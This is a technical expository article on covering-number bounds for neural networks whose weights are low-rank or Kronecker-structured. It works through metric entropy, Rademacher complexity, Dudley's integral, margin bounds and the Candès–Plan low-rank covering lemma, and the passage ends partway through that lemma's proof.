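# Covering-number bounds for neural networks with low-rank and Kronecker-structured weights

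## Low-rank and Kronecker-structured weights, and what a covering number measures

Covering-number bounds are guarantees about how well a neural network will perform on data outside its training set. They depend on the covering number, which is the number of balls of a fixed radius needed to cover the set of all networks that training could have produced. A smaller covering number gives a stronger guarantee. Low-rank and Kronecker-structured weights make the covering number small because a few thousand numbers can determine a matrix with a million entries. A low-rank matrix is a product of two thin matrices, and a Kronecker product consists of scaled copies of one small matrix.

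### The generalisation gap and overparameterisation

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate. Training adjusts the weights until the network has a small average loss on a set of examples, where the loss $l$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, define the generalisation gap of a network $F$ trained on $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ as

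$$\text{GAP} = \mathbb{E}\big[l(F(x),y)\big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(F(x_i),y_i),$$

the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. If a classifier errs on 2% of its training images and on 7% of new ones, the gap is 0.05. With a loss between 0 and 1 the gap can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous.

If a network is fixed before anyone looks at the data, the law of large numbers keeps the gap small. Training breaks that assumption because it selects the network using the examples, and may select one that happens to suit them. The usual remedy is to bound the gap for every network in a class at once, so that the bound covers whichever one training returns. The bound depends on the size of the class, and the obvious measure of that size is the number of weights.

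That measure works badly for modern networks. According to Ledent and colleagues, the tightest bounds of this kind scale as $\sqrt{PL/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a network with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers trained on $N$ examples. Such a bound is vacuous once $P$ reaches $N$, so it is vacuous for any overparameterised network, meaning one with more parameters than training examples. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, compare well-known image classifiers, from AlexNet to ViT-G/14, with the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet competition. All of them have more parameters than there are images, the largest by a factor of about 1,000. Even with $L = 1$, that factor gives a bound near 32 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

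A sharper proof for the same class would not help much. Petersen and Zech quote a lower bound in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension equals the number of examples, for any learning algorithm there is some data distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the error rate exceeds the best achievable in the class by more than 5.6 percentage points. Real images need not resemble that distribution, but the bound rules out a good guarantee that holds for all data and all networks of that size.

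In practice, unlike in the worst case, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complicated the fitted function is. In one demonstration, Petersen and Zech fit a smooth curve from 18 points using combinations of up to 40 fixed functions, always taking the solution with the smallest coefficients. Fifteen functions give a good fit. Eighteen, just enough to pass through every point, give a curve that swings wildly between the points, and 40 give the best fit of all. The size of the coefficients also peaks at 18 functions.

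This is the reason to consider a restricted class. If training tends to produce networks of a special kind, the bound need only cover those networks. But the restriction has to be well chosen. Petersen and Zech also bound the gap for networks whose output changes at most a constant times as fast as their input. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, but it shrinks with the number of examples $N$ only as $N^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. At $d = 1{,}000$ and 1.2 million examples, this factor is 0.986, so the examples barely reduce the bound.

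Restricting rank is more promising. Ledent and colleagues review evidence that gradient-based training of deep networks drives the weight matrices towards approximately low rank. They also prove bounds in which the required number of examples grows as $wrL^2$ for width $w$, rank $r$ and depth $L$, again up to logarithms. A bound that counts every weight grows as $w^2L^2$, since the network has about $w^2L$ weights. At width 1,024 and rank 10, the low-rank bound is smaller by a factor of about 100.

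### Singular values, rank and matrix norms

Every real matrix $A$ has a singular value decomposition,

$$A = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

in which the vectors $u_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the $v_i$. Geometrically, $A$ takes the direction $v_i$, stretches it by the singular value $s_i$ and turns it into the direction $u_i$. Four measures of a matrix follow from these numbers:

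- The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.
- The spectral norm $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value, $s_1$, which is the most that $A$ can stretch any vector.
- The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of $\sum_i s_i^2$. It also equals the square root of the sum of squared entries, so it is the ordinary length of the matrix written out as one long vector.
- The Schatten-$p$ quantity is $\sum_i s_i^p$. At $p = 2$ it is the squared Frobenius norm, and as $p$ falls to 0 it approaches the rank.

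A 4 by 4 matrix with singular values 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 has rank 4, although two of its directions hardly matter. Its Schatten-$p$ quantity is 1.26 at $p = 2$, where the two smallest singular values contribute almost nothing, 1.61 at $p = 1$, and 3.36 at $p = 0.1$, where those two contribute about 1.4. Intermediate values of $p$ give a softened version of rank, which suits trained matrices because their small singular values are rarely exactly zero.

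Small $p$ is also linked to depth. In a network without nonlinear functions, the $L$ weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $A$. Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem that the smallest possible sum of squared weights, among all ways of factoring $A$ into $L$ sufficiently wide layers, is $L$ times the Schatten quantity of $A$ at $p = 2/L$. In a 20-layer linear network, the routine training penalty on squared weights therefore acts as a penalty on the Schatten quantity at $p = 0.1$, which is close to a penalty on rank.

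Vershynin (2025) proves in *High-Dimensional Probability* that keeping only the $k$ largest singular values of a matrix gives the closest rank-$k$ matrix in spectral norm, with an error of exactly $s_{k+1}$. For the 4 by 4 example, the best rank-2 approximation has an error of 0.1.

The choice of norm can change a bound by orders of magnitude. A matrix of rank $r$ satisfies $\|A\| \le \|A\|_F \le \sqrt{r}\,\|A\|$, with equality on the right when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Some older bounds on the gap contain the product of the squared Frobenius norms of all layers. Ledent and colleagues point out that this product is $r^L$ if each of the $L$ layers has spectral norm 1, rank $r$ and equal nonzero singular values. With rank 10 and five layers, it is 100,000, while the product of the spectral norms is 1.

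An $m \times n$ matrix of rank at most $k$ is the product of an $m \times k$ matrix and a $k \times n$ matrix, which together have $k(m+n)$ entries. For a 1024 by 1024 matrix and $k = 10$, the factors have 20,480 entries, compared with 1,048,576 in an unrestricted matrix. The entries of the product are not independent, because changing one number in a factor shifts a whole row or column of the product. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) says that they "reuse" the same features.

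### Kronecker products

The Kronecker product $A \otimes B$ replaces each entry $a_{ij}$ of $A$ by the block $a_{ij}B$. With two 2 by 2 matrices,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eight entries of $A$ and $B$ determine all sixteen entries of their Kronecker product. Strictly, seven numbers are enough, because doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves the product unchanged. The saving grows quickly with size. Two 32 by 32 matrices have 2,048 entries in total, while their 1024 by 1024 Kronecker product has 1,048,576.

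The 4 by 4 matrix above has no zeros on its diagonal and only zeros below it, so it has full rank, as is typical of Kronecker products. The singular values of $A \otimes B$ are all the products of a singular value of $A$ with one of $B$. Ranks, spectral norms and Frobenius norms therefore multiply, as *KiRA* (Taki and Fattah, 2026) notes in its work on fine-tuning large models. Two invertible 32 by 32 factors, which have 2,048 entries in total, give a matrix of rank 1,024, whereas a low-rank factorisation with the same number of entries reaches rank 1.

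The Kronecker class can be small even when its matrices have high rank. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) stresses that not every matrix is a single Kronecker product, and that factors of rank at most $r$ give only some of the matrices of rank up to $r^2$. Taki and Fattah quantify the trade-off when $A$ is a fixed $p \times p$ matrix and only $B$ can vary. The $d \times d$ matrices $A \otimes B$ then form a space of dimension $d^2/p^2$, so doubling $p$ doubles the rank that $A$ contributes and quarters the dimension.

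Neither structure contains the other. The identity matrix is a Kronecker product of two smaller identities and has full rank. Conversely, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a generic rank-one matrix is far from being a Kronecker product. An 8 by 8 matrix of this kind is a sum of no fewer than four Kronecker products with factors of sizes 2 by 2 and 4 by 4. The least number of terms in such a sum is the separation rank. For a generic 1024 by 1024 rank-one matrix and 32 by 32 factors, the separation rank is 1,024, the largest possible value. A class that is small by one measure can be as complicated as possible by the other, and the choice between them should depend on what trained weights look like.

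### Nets, covering numbers and metric entropy

Both structures describe each matrix with few numbers. A covering number turns this into a measure of size that a proof can use. Let $K$ be a set with a metric. An $\varepsilon$-net of $K$ is a finite subset of $K$ such that every point of $K$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of some point in the subset. The covering number $\mathcal{N}(K, \varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-net, and the metric entropy is its natural logarithm, $\ln \mathcal{N}(K, \varepsilon)$. For example, the interval from $-1$ to $1$ has covering number 10 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Ten points spaced 0.2 apart, starting at $-0.9$, are enough. Nine points are too few because each covers a length of at most 0.2, and the interval has length 2.

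Conventions differ slightly. Vershynin takes logarithms to base 2, so the entropy is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a point of $K$ to accuracy $\varepsilon$; multiplying by 0.693 converts it to natural logarithms. Petersen and Zech allow the centres of the balls to lie outside $K$. Replacing each such centre by a point of $K$ in the same ball gives a net contained in $K$ at twice the radius, so the difference affects only constants. The choice of metric matters more, because a covering number is defined only with respect to a metric, and two matrices can be close in spectral norm but far apart in Frobenius norm.

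Comparing volumes gives the covering number of the unit ball $B$ in $n$ dimensions almost exactly. Vershynin gives the argument for Euclidean distance, but it works unchanged for any norm.

1. Choose a point of $B$, then a second point more than $\varepsilon$ away from it, then a third more than $\varepsilon$ away from both, and continue for as long as such a point exists.
2. Suppose the process has produced $M$ points. The balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around them do not overlap, since a shared point would put two of the centres within $\varepsilon$ of each other.
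3. All $M$ small balls lie inside the ball of radius $1 + \varepsilon/2$ around the origin.
4. Volume in $n$ dimensions grows as the $n$-th power of the radius. Comparing the total volume of the small balls with that of the large one gives $M(\varepsilon/2)^n \le (1+\varepsilon/2)^n$, and hence

$$M \le \left(1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right)^n.$$

5. The process must therefore stop. When it does, every point of $B$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen point, because otherwise that point could join the list. The chosen points form an $\varepsilon$-net.

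For $\varepsilon \le 1$ we have $1 \le 1/\varepsilon$, which simplifies the bound to $(3/\varepsilon)^n$. Volume also gives a limit from below. If $\mathcal{N}$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover $B$, their total volume is at least that of $B$, so $\mathcal{N} \ge (1/\varepsilon)^n$. Together,

$$n \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; \ln \mathcal{N}(B,\varepsilon) \;\le\; n \ln\frac{3}{\varepsilon} \qquad (0 < \varepsilon \le 1).$$

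The entropy grows linearly with the dimension $n$ but only logarithmically with $1/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ adds just $0.69\,n$ to the upper bound. The lower bound also contains the factor $n$, so no choice of points can avoid it. To make the entropy substantially smaller, we need to cover a set with fewer dimensions.

For each description of a 1024 by 1024 matrix, the table gives the upper bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a unit ball whose dimension equals the number of parameters in that description.

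| Form of the matrix | Numbers | Largest rank | $n \ln(3/\varepsilon)$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 3,570,000 |
| Two rank-10 factors | 20,480 | 10 | 69,700 |
| Kronecker product of two 32 by 32 matrices | 2,048 | 1,024 | 6,970 |

Bounds on the gap grow roughly as the square root of the ratio of the entropy to the number of examples. With 1.2 million examples, and ignoring constants, this gives 1.7 for the unrestricted matrix, 0.24 for the low-rank one and 0.08 for the Kronecker product. These figures are only a first indication, because they come from counting points in the space of factors. A net for the matrices themselves must also control how an error in one factor affects the product.

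Zhang and Kileel (2023), in *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond*, prove a general theorem which confirms that the number of parameters is the right quantity to count. The theorem applies to sets parametrized by polynomials in $n$ variables inside a space of much larger dimension $N$. Low-rank matrices and Kronecker products both form such sets, since their entries are degree-two polynomials in the entries of the factors. Within the unit ball, the metric entropy of such a set is at most $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ plus a term of order $n \ln N$. For a 1024 by 1024 matrix, $\ln N$ is about 14, so the second term dominates at moderate precision. Zhang and Kileel note that arguments tailored to a particular set can sometimes remove the dependence on $N$, which is a good reason to construct a separate cover for each structured class.

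### The steps of a derivation

A guarantee for a network with structured weights takes five steps:

1. Choose the class of weight matrices, including limits on their norms, and the metric in which to cover it.
2. Construct a net for a single matrix and count its points.
3. Combine the nets of all the layers into one for the whole network. If the nonlinear functions never increase the distance between two vectors, an error in one layer's output grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) names the interaction of nonlinear functions with low-rank weights as what makes the effect on generalisation hard to study.
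4. Convert the entropy of the network class into a bound on the generalisation gap.
5. Check the result, beginning with whether the bound is below the largest value the gap could take.

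## From a covering number to a bound on the generalisation gap

The conversion from metric entropy to a bound on the generalisation gap determines which distance a net must control and at what radius, so it makes sense to work out the conversion before constructing any net. The simplest version uses a single net and three short steps.

### The bound from a single net

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than the network's output does. Suppose also that the $N$ training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. Petersen and Zech warn that real data sets typically violate independence, because preference and availability influence what people collect. All the bounds below still assume independence.

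Start with one network $F$, fixed before anyone sees the data. Its training loss is an average of $N$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{GAP}(F)| > t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

With 50,000 examples, a deviation of more than 0.01 has a probability below 1 in 10,000.

Next take $M$ networks, all fixed in advance. The probability that at least one of them deviates by more than $t$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2Me^{-2Nt^2}$. This is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a chosen failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $M$ networks have a gap of at most

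$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The bound depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, so proofs work with metric entropy, which is the logarithm of the covering number. Multiplying the number of networks by a million adds only 13.8 to the numerator.

A class $\mathcal{F}$ of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, so the last step passes from a net to the whole class. Choose a net such that every $F$ in $\mathcal{F}$ has a member $F'$ of the net whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of $F$'s output at every possible input. Replacing $F$ by $F'$ changes the expected loss by at most $\varepsilon$ and the training loss by at most $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class therefore satisfies

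$$\text{GAP} \le 2\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Petersen and Zech prove a version of this for any Lipschitz loss and any bounded range of outputs.

The proof requires outputs to be close, and closeness of weights matters only because it ensures this. For a single linear layer $x \mapsto Ax$ with inputs of length at most 1, the outputs of $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most the spectral norm $\|A - A'\|$, so a spectral-norm net for the matrices is enough. A Frobenius-norm net also works, because the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm.

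The radius involves a trade-off between the two terms. If the entropy is $D\ln(C/\varepsilon)$, then $\varepsilon = \sqrt{D/N}$ gives

$$\text{GAP} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{D\ln\!\big(C\sqrt{N/D}\big) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{D/N}$ up to a logarithm.

### A worked example

For linear networks $x \mapsto Ax$ with unit-norm inputs, where $A$ is a 1000 by 1000 matrix of rank at most 10 and Frobenius norm at most 1, the entropy is at most $20{,}010\,\ln(9/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is about 136,100, so the net may have as many as $10^{59{,}000}$ points. A failure probability of $\delta = 0.01$ adds only 5.3 to the numerator of the generalisation bound.

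| Examples | Square-root term | Bound at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Lowest bound for any $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

At 50,000 examples the bound is vacuous at every radius. With the best radius it drops below 1 at about 64,000 examples, when the matrix has about 16 times as many entries as there are examples. The bound is therefore informative for an overparameterised model, but only weakly, because guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 takes 10 million examples, or ten per matrix entry. The low-rank restriction still helps at that size. An unrestricted matrix in the same unit ball has entropy at most $10^6\ln(3/\varepsilon)$, which gives a bound of 0.55.

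### Rademacher complexity

The single-net argument has two inconvenient requirements. The net must exist before the data do, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to networks fixed in advance, and it must be accurate at inputs that nobody has observed. Rademacher complexity removes both. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of loss functions $h(x,y) = l(F(x),y)$ for $F$ in $\mathcal{F}$, and let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal{H}$ on the sample is

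$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i).$$

For each draw of the signs, the supremum selects the network whose losses correlate best with them. A class with one member has complexity 0, because each sign has mean zero. If the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, the best pattern has a one exactly where the sign is positive, so the complexity is 1/2.

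Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the standard result that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$\text{GAP} \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

A complexity of 1/2 makes the bound on the generalisation gap vacuous. Bartlett and colleagues point out that standard networks can fit arbitrary labels, so a measure that only counts the labellings a network can produce cannot distinguish the network from the class of all functions.

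Yang (2019), in *ECE543 Project Paper*, a course report on the work of Bartlett and colleagues, writes out the proof that the expected largest gap in the class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity. The proof introduces an imaginary second sample of the same size. The expected loss equals the expected average loss on this second sample, so the expected largest gap is at most the expected largest difference between the two samples' average losses. Exchanging the $i$-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so multiplying each difference by a random sign leaves the expectation unchanged. Splitting the signed sum into one sum for each sample then gives the factor of two.

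The rest of the proof turns this statement about expectations into one that holds with high probability. Replacing one example changes the largest gap and the complexity by at most $1/N$ each. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent variables, then shows that both quantities are close to their expectations with high probability. The last term has a factor of 3 because the bound includes the deviation of the gap once and that of the complexity twice.

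### Dudley's entropy integral

To bound the Rademacher complexity by covering numbers, measure the distance between two loss functions by the root mean square of their differences over the training examples. A result called the finite class lemma covers the case of finitely many vectors: if $W$ is a finite set of vectors of length at most $\ell$, the expected value of $\sup_{w\in W}\sum_i\sigma_i w_i$ is at most $\ell\sqrt{2\ln|W|}$. One could apply the lemma to a single net, as before. Dudley's method, known as chaining, uses a whole sequence of nets:

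1. Take nets of radius 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. One point is enough for the first, since all losses lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each $h$, find the nearest point in every net. Write $h$ as the sum of the steps from each of these points to the next, plus a small remainder.
3. A step from the net of radius $2u$ to the net of radius $u$ has length at most $3u$, and there are at most $\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},u)^2$ such steps. By the finite class lemma, they contribute at most $6u\sqrt{\ln\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},u)/N}$.
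4. Add the contributions and compare the sum with an integral.

Bartlett and colleagues give the result with explicit constants. In the root-mean-square metric it reads

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{H}) \le \inf_{\alpha>0}\left(4\alpha + \frac{12}{\sqrt{N}}\int_{\alpha}^{1}\sqrt{\ln\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},u)}\;du\right).$$

Fine nets have enormous numbers of points, but the steps between them are short, so they add little to the total.

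For an entropy of $D\ln(C/u)$ the integral converges even at $\alpha = 0$. The average of $\ln(1/u)$ over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The integral is therefore at most $\sqrt{D(1+\ln C)}$, which gives

$$\text{GAP} \le 24\sqrt{\frac{D(1+\ln C)}{N}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Dudley's bound is of order $\sqrt{D/N}$, without the factor $\ln(N/D)$ of the single-net bound. In practice, removing this factor does not help for such a class, because the constant in Dudley's bound is much larger. In the worked example with 10 million training examples, Dudley's bound is 1.9 and the single-net bound is 0.10. Dudley's bound would need about 3.7 billion training examples to reach 0.10.

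Chaining gives a better bound than a single net when the entropy grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Norm constraints typically give entropy of the form $K/\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ depends on the norms. The best single net then yields a bound of order $(K/N)^{1/4}$, while chaining with Dudley's integral yields $\sqrt{K/N}$ times a logarithm. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples with a single net and roughly four times as many with chaining. The entropy bound of Bartlett and colleagues has the form $K/\varepsilon^2$, so their proof uses Dudley's integral.

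The $\sqrt{D/N}$ rate also carries over to deep networks with exactly low-rank weights. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, bound their Rademacher complexity by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,P\ln N}{N}}, \qquad P = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell\,(m_\ell + m_{\ell+1}),$$

where layer $\ell$ has rank $s_\ell$ and a weight matrix with sides $m_\ell$ and $m_{\ell+1}$. The number $P$ counts the entries of the low-rank factors, and the constant includes the largest value the output can take.

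### Why covers use the training inputs

Rademacher complexity depends on the class only through its losses on the training examples, so two networks that agree on those examples count as one, even if they differ elsewhere. The net may also depend on the sample, because the proof fixes the examples before drawing the random signs. As Yang notes, the cover must use Euclidean distance because the finite class lemma measures vectors by Euclidean length. A net that is accurate at every possible input also works, but it may be far larger than necessary.

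The saving can be substantial. If the inputs to a layer span only $k$ dimensions, Ledent and colleagues observe, any weight matrix acts on them exactly like some matrix of rank at most $k$. Bartlett and colleagues use the training inputs in another way. They collect them as the rows of a matrix $X$ and cover the products $XA$ instead of the matrices $A$. For $d \times m$ matrices whose column lengths sum to at most $a$, the entropy in Frobenius norm is at most

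$$\left\lceil\frac{a^2\,\|X\|_F^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2dm),$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number. The dimensions of the matrix enter only through the logarithm. Earlier proofs covered the parameters of every weight matrix directly and, as Bartlett and colleagues point out, paid a factor equal to the number of parameters. The price of avoiding that factor is an entropy that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and depends on the norms.

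The sample is not known in advance, so entropy estimates usually hold for any $N$ inputs whose norms are at most a given bound. Ledent and colleagues require their covers to be accurate at each training input separately. This stronger condition guarantees the root-mean-square accuracy needed for Dudley's bound, because the average of the squared errors cannot exceed the largest squared error.

### Classification and the margin loss

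The natural loss for a classifier, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is not Lipschitz in the network's outputs. Two networks with almost identical outputs can give different answers, so a net for the outputs does not give a bound on the error rate. The margin loss avoids this problem. A multiclass classifier outputs a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so it is negative when the answer is wrong. For a chosen threshold $\gamma > 0$, the margin loss is 1 if the margin is zero or less, 0 if it is at least $\gamma$, and decreases linearly in between.

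If no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the margin moves by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the loss by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. The margin loss is therefore $2/\gamma$-Lipschitz, and it is never smaller than the zero-one loss. Ledent and colleagues conclude that

$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer}] \;\le\; \text{GAP} + I_\gamma,$$

where GAP refers to the margin loss and $I_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ permits a coarser net but counts more training examples as errors. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Ledent and colleagues take the largest $\gamma$ for which $I_\gamma$ is at most 0.1.

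The effect of a small margin on the bound depends on the form of the entropy. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the Lipschitz constant is 20, so keeping the losses within 0.01 of each other requires a net of radius 0.0005. In the worked example this raises the bound at 10 million examples only from 0.10 to 0.12, because the radius appears inside a logarithm. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, $1/\gamma$ multiplies the main term, so the same margin makes that term ten times as large as at $\gamma = 1$.

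Their experiments suggest that the bound should include the margin. When they trained a version of the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the product of the layers' spectral norms kept growing after the difference between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins were similar for genuine and random labels, but after they were divided by the bound's complexity term, they were clearly smaller for random labels. The bound therefore tracks the difficulty of the task, but its numerical value can still be large.

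### Excess risk and localisation

The generalisation gap compares one network's loss on two sets of data, while excess risk is the expected loss of the trained network minus the lowest expected loss in the class. Bartlett and colleagues, however, use "excess risk" for test error minus training error, which is an estimate of the gap. A bound on the gap also implies one on the excess risk. If training finds the network with the lowest training loss, the argument of Petersen and Zech shows that its excess risk is at most twice the largest absolute gap in the class.

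Excess risk can be much smaller than the generalisation gap. Even a fixed classifier with a true error rate of 10% has a training error that fluctuates by about 0.003 on 10,000 examples, so no theorem can make the gap shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$ in general. Much of this fluctuation cancels when two similar networks are compared on the same examples. Localisation uses this cancellation by restricting the analysis to networks near the best one. Suzuki and colleagues define the local Rademacher complexity at radius $r$ as the Rademacher complexity of the functions in a class that have root-mean-square size at most $r$ over the whole data distribution. For differences from the best predictor, this complexity is of order $r\sqrt{D/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the entropy has the form $D\ln(C/\varepsilon)$.

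The faster rate also needs a condition on the loss. Let $F^*$ be the best network in the class, and suppose that a network at root-mean-square distance $r$ from it has an excess risk of at least $cr^2$ for some constant $c > 0$. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The trained network $\hat F$ has a training loss no higher than that of $F^*$. Its excess risk is therefore no more than the error that the sample makes in estimating the difference between their losses.
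2. If $\hat F$ is at distance $r$ from $F^*$, this error is at most $Kr\sqrt{D/N}$, where $K$ contains constants and logarithms.
3. Combining the two gives $cr^2 \le Kr\sqrt{D/N}$, and so $r \le (K/c)\sqrt{D/N}$.
4. Substituting this value of $r$ into the error gives an excess risk of at most $(K^2/c)\,D/N$.

A full proof must also account for $r$ being unknown, and it adds a term of order $\ln(1/\delta)/N$. In the worked example with 10 million examples, $\sqrt{D/N}$ is 0.045 and $D/N$ is 0.002, ignoring constants.

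Squared loss satisfies the growth condition with $c = 1$ when the class contains the function that gives the average label at each input, because the excess risk is then exactly $r^2$. The condition is not guaranteed in classification, and the earlier general lower bound of $\sqrt{k/(320N)}$ for a class of VC dimension $k$ applies to excess risk, so no algorithm can achieve the fast rate for every distribution without a condition on the data. Fast rates for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a low-rank matrix added to its frozen weights, also apply to excess risk and leave the generalisation gap at the slower rate. Suzuki and colleagues instead use localisation to extend a bound from a compressed network to the original.

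### Choosing the rank and norm after training

Every bound so far applies to a class fixed before training, such as matrices of rank at most 10 and norm at most 1. In practice, people train first and measure the rank and norm afterwards. Inserting the measured values into the formula is invalid because the choice of class then depends on the data. Taking another union bound, over classes, fixes this.

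For matrices, let the class with index $(k,j)$ contain those of rank at most $k$ and Frobenius norm at most $1.01^j$, for $k, j = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ Give each class the failure probability

$$\delta_{k,j} = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)\,j(j+1)}.$$

These probabilities add up to $\delta$, because the sum of $1/(k(k+1))$ over all $k$ is 1. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the bounds hold at once, and we get a post hoc bound by using the one for the smallest class that contains the trained matrix.

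A matrix of rank 10 and norm 2 belongs to the class with $k = 10$ and $j = 70$. The smaller failure probability adds $\ln(10\cdot 11\cdot 70\cdot 71) \approx 13$ to an entropy of about 150,000, which changes the bound at 10 million examples by less than 0.00001. Rounding the norm up to the next grid value adds more, up to $20{,}010\,\ln 1.01 \approx 199$. On a coarser grid, where each norm limit is double the last, rounding could add as much as 13,900. A fine grid is therefore better, since the extra classes add very little to the bound.

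In deep networks the grid has several dimensions for every layer, and its effect on the bound is no longer negligible. Bartlett and colleagues take a grid over the margin, the size of the data and two norms per layer. This raises their leading constant from 72 to 144 and adds logarithms of all the norms to the confidence term. The grid must also cover every value that might occur. Yang found that the published proof's treatment of very large margins was not properly justified, and repaired it by letting the margin index run over all integers.

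Ledent and colleagues also let the Schatten index $p$ of each layer vary, so that the user can choose after training how strictly to count small singular values. Since $p$ is continuous, their proof has to show that moving it to the nearest grid value barely changes the bound. The leading constant rises from 240 to 480, and for a loss between 0 and 1 an extra term appears,

$$6\sqrt{\frac{5+\Theta_{\log}}{N}},$$

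where $\Theta_{\log}$ collects logarithms of the width and the norms and grows with depth. For three layers of width 1,000, with all spectral norms and the input norm equal to 1, $\Theta_{\log}$ is about 830. The extra term alone is then 0.71 at 60,000 examples and 0.05 at 10 million.

Published comparisons tend to omit what the union bound adds to the generalisation bound. Ledent and colleagues leave out all logarithmic factors when they plot their bounds against earlier ones, partly because some of the earlier works do not include the union bound that a post hoc guarantee requires. Like Bartlett and colleagues, they can measure each weight matrix by its distance from a reference matrix, such as its value before training. Even with the grid, this reference must be fixed before anyone sees the data.

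## Covering the set of low-rank matrices

The worked example for linear networks used an entropy bound of $20{,}010\ln(9/\varepsilon)$ for 1000 by 1000 matrices of rank at most 10. Candès and Plan (2009) proved the lemma behind this bound in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery*, while studying how many random measurements are enough to reconstruct a low-rank matrix. The lemma is also useful for Kronecker-structured weights, because rearranging the entries of a sum of Kronecker products gives a low-rank matrix.

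### The lemma of Candès and Plan

Let $S_r$ be the set of $n_1 \times n_2$ matrices of rank at most $r$ and Frobenius norm 1. For every $\varepsilon \le 1$, this set has an $\varepsilon$-net in Frobenius norm with at most

$$\left(\frac{9}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(n_1+n_2+1)\,r}$$

points. The proof writes each matrix as $X = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, its singular value decomposition (SVD). Here $U$ is $n_1 \times r$ and $V$ is $n_2 \times r$, both with orthonormal columns, and $\Sigma$ is an $r \times r$ diagonal matrix holding the singular values $s_1, \dots, s_r$. The idea is to cover $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ separately, each to accuracy $\varepsilon/3$, and multiply the results.

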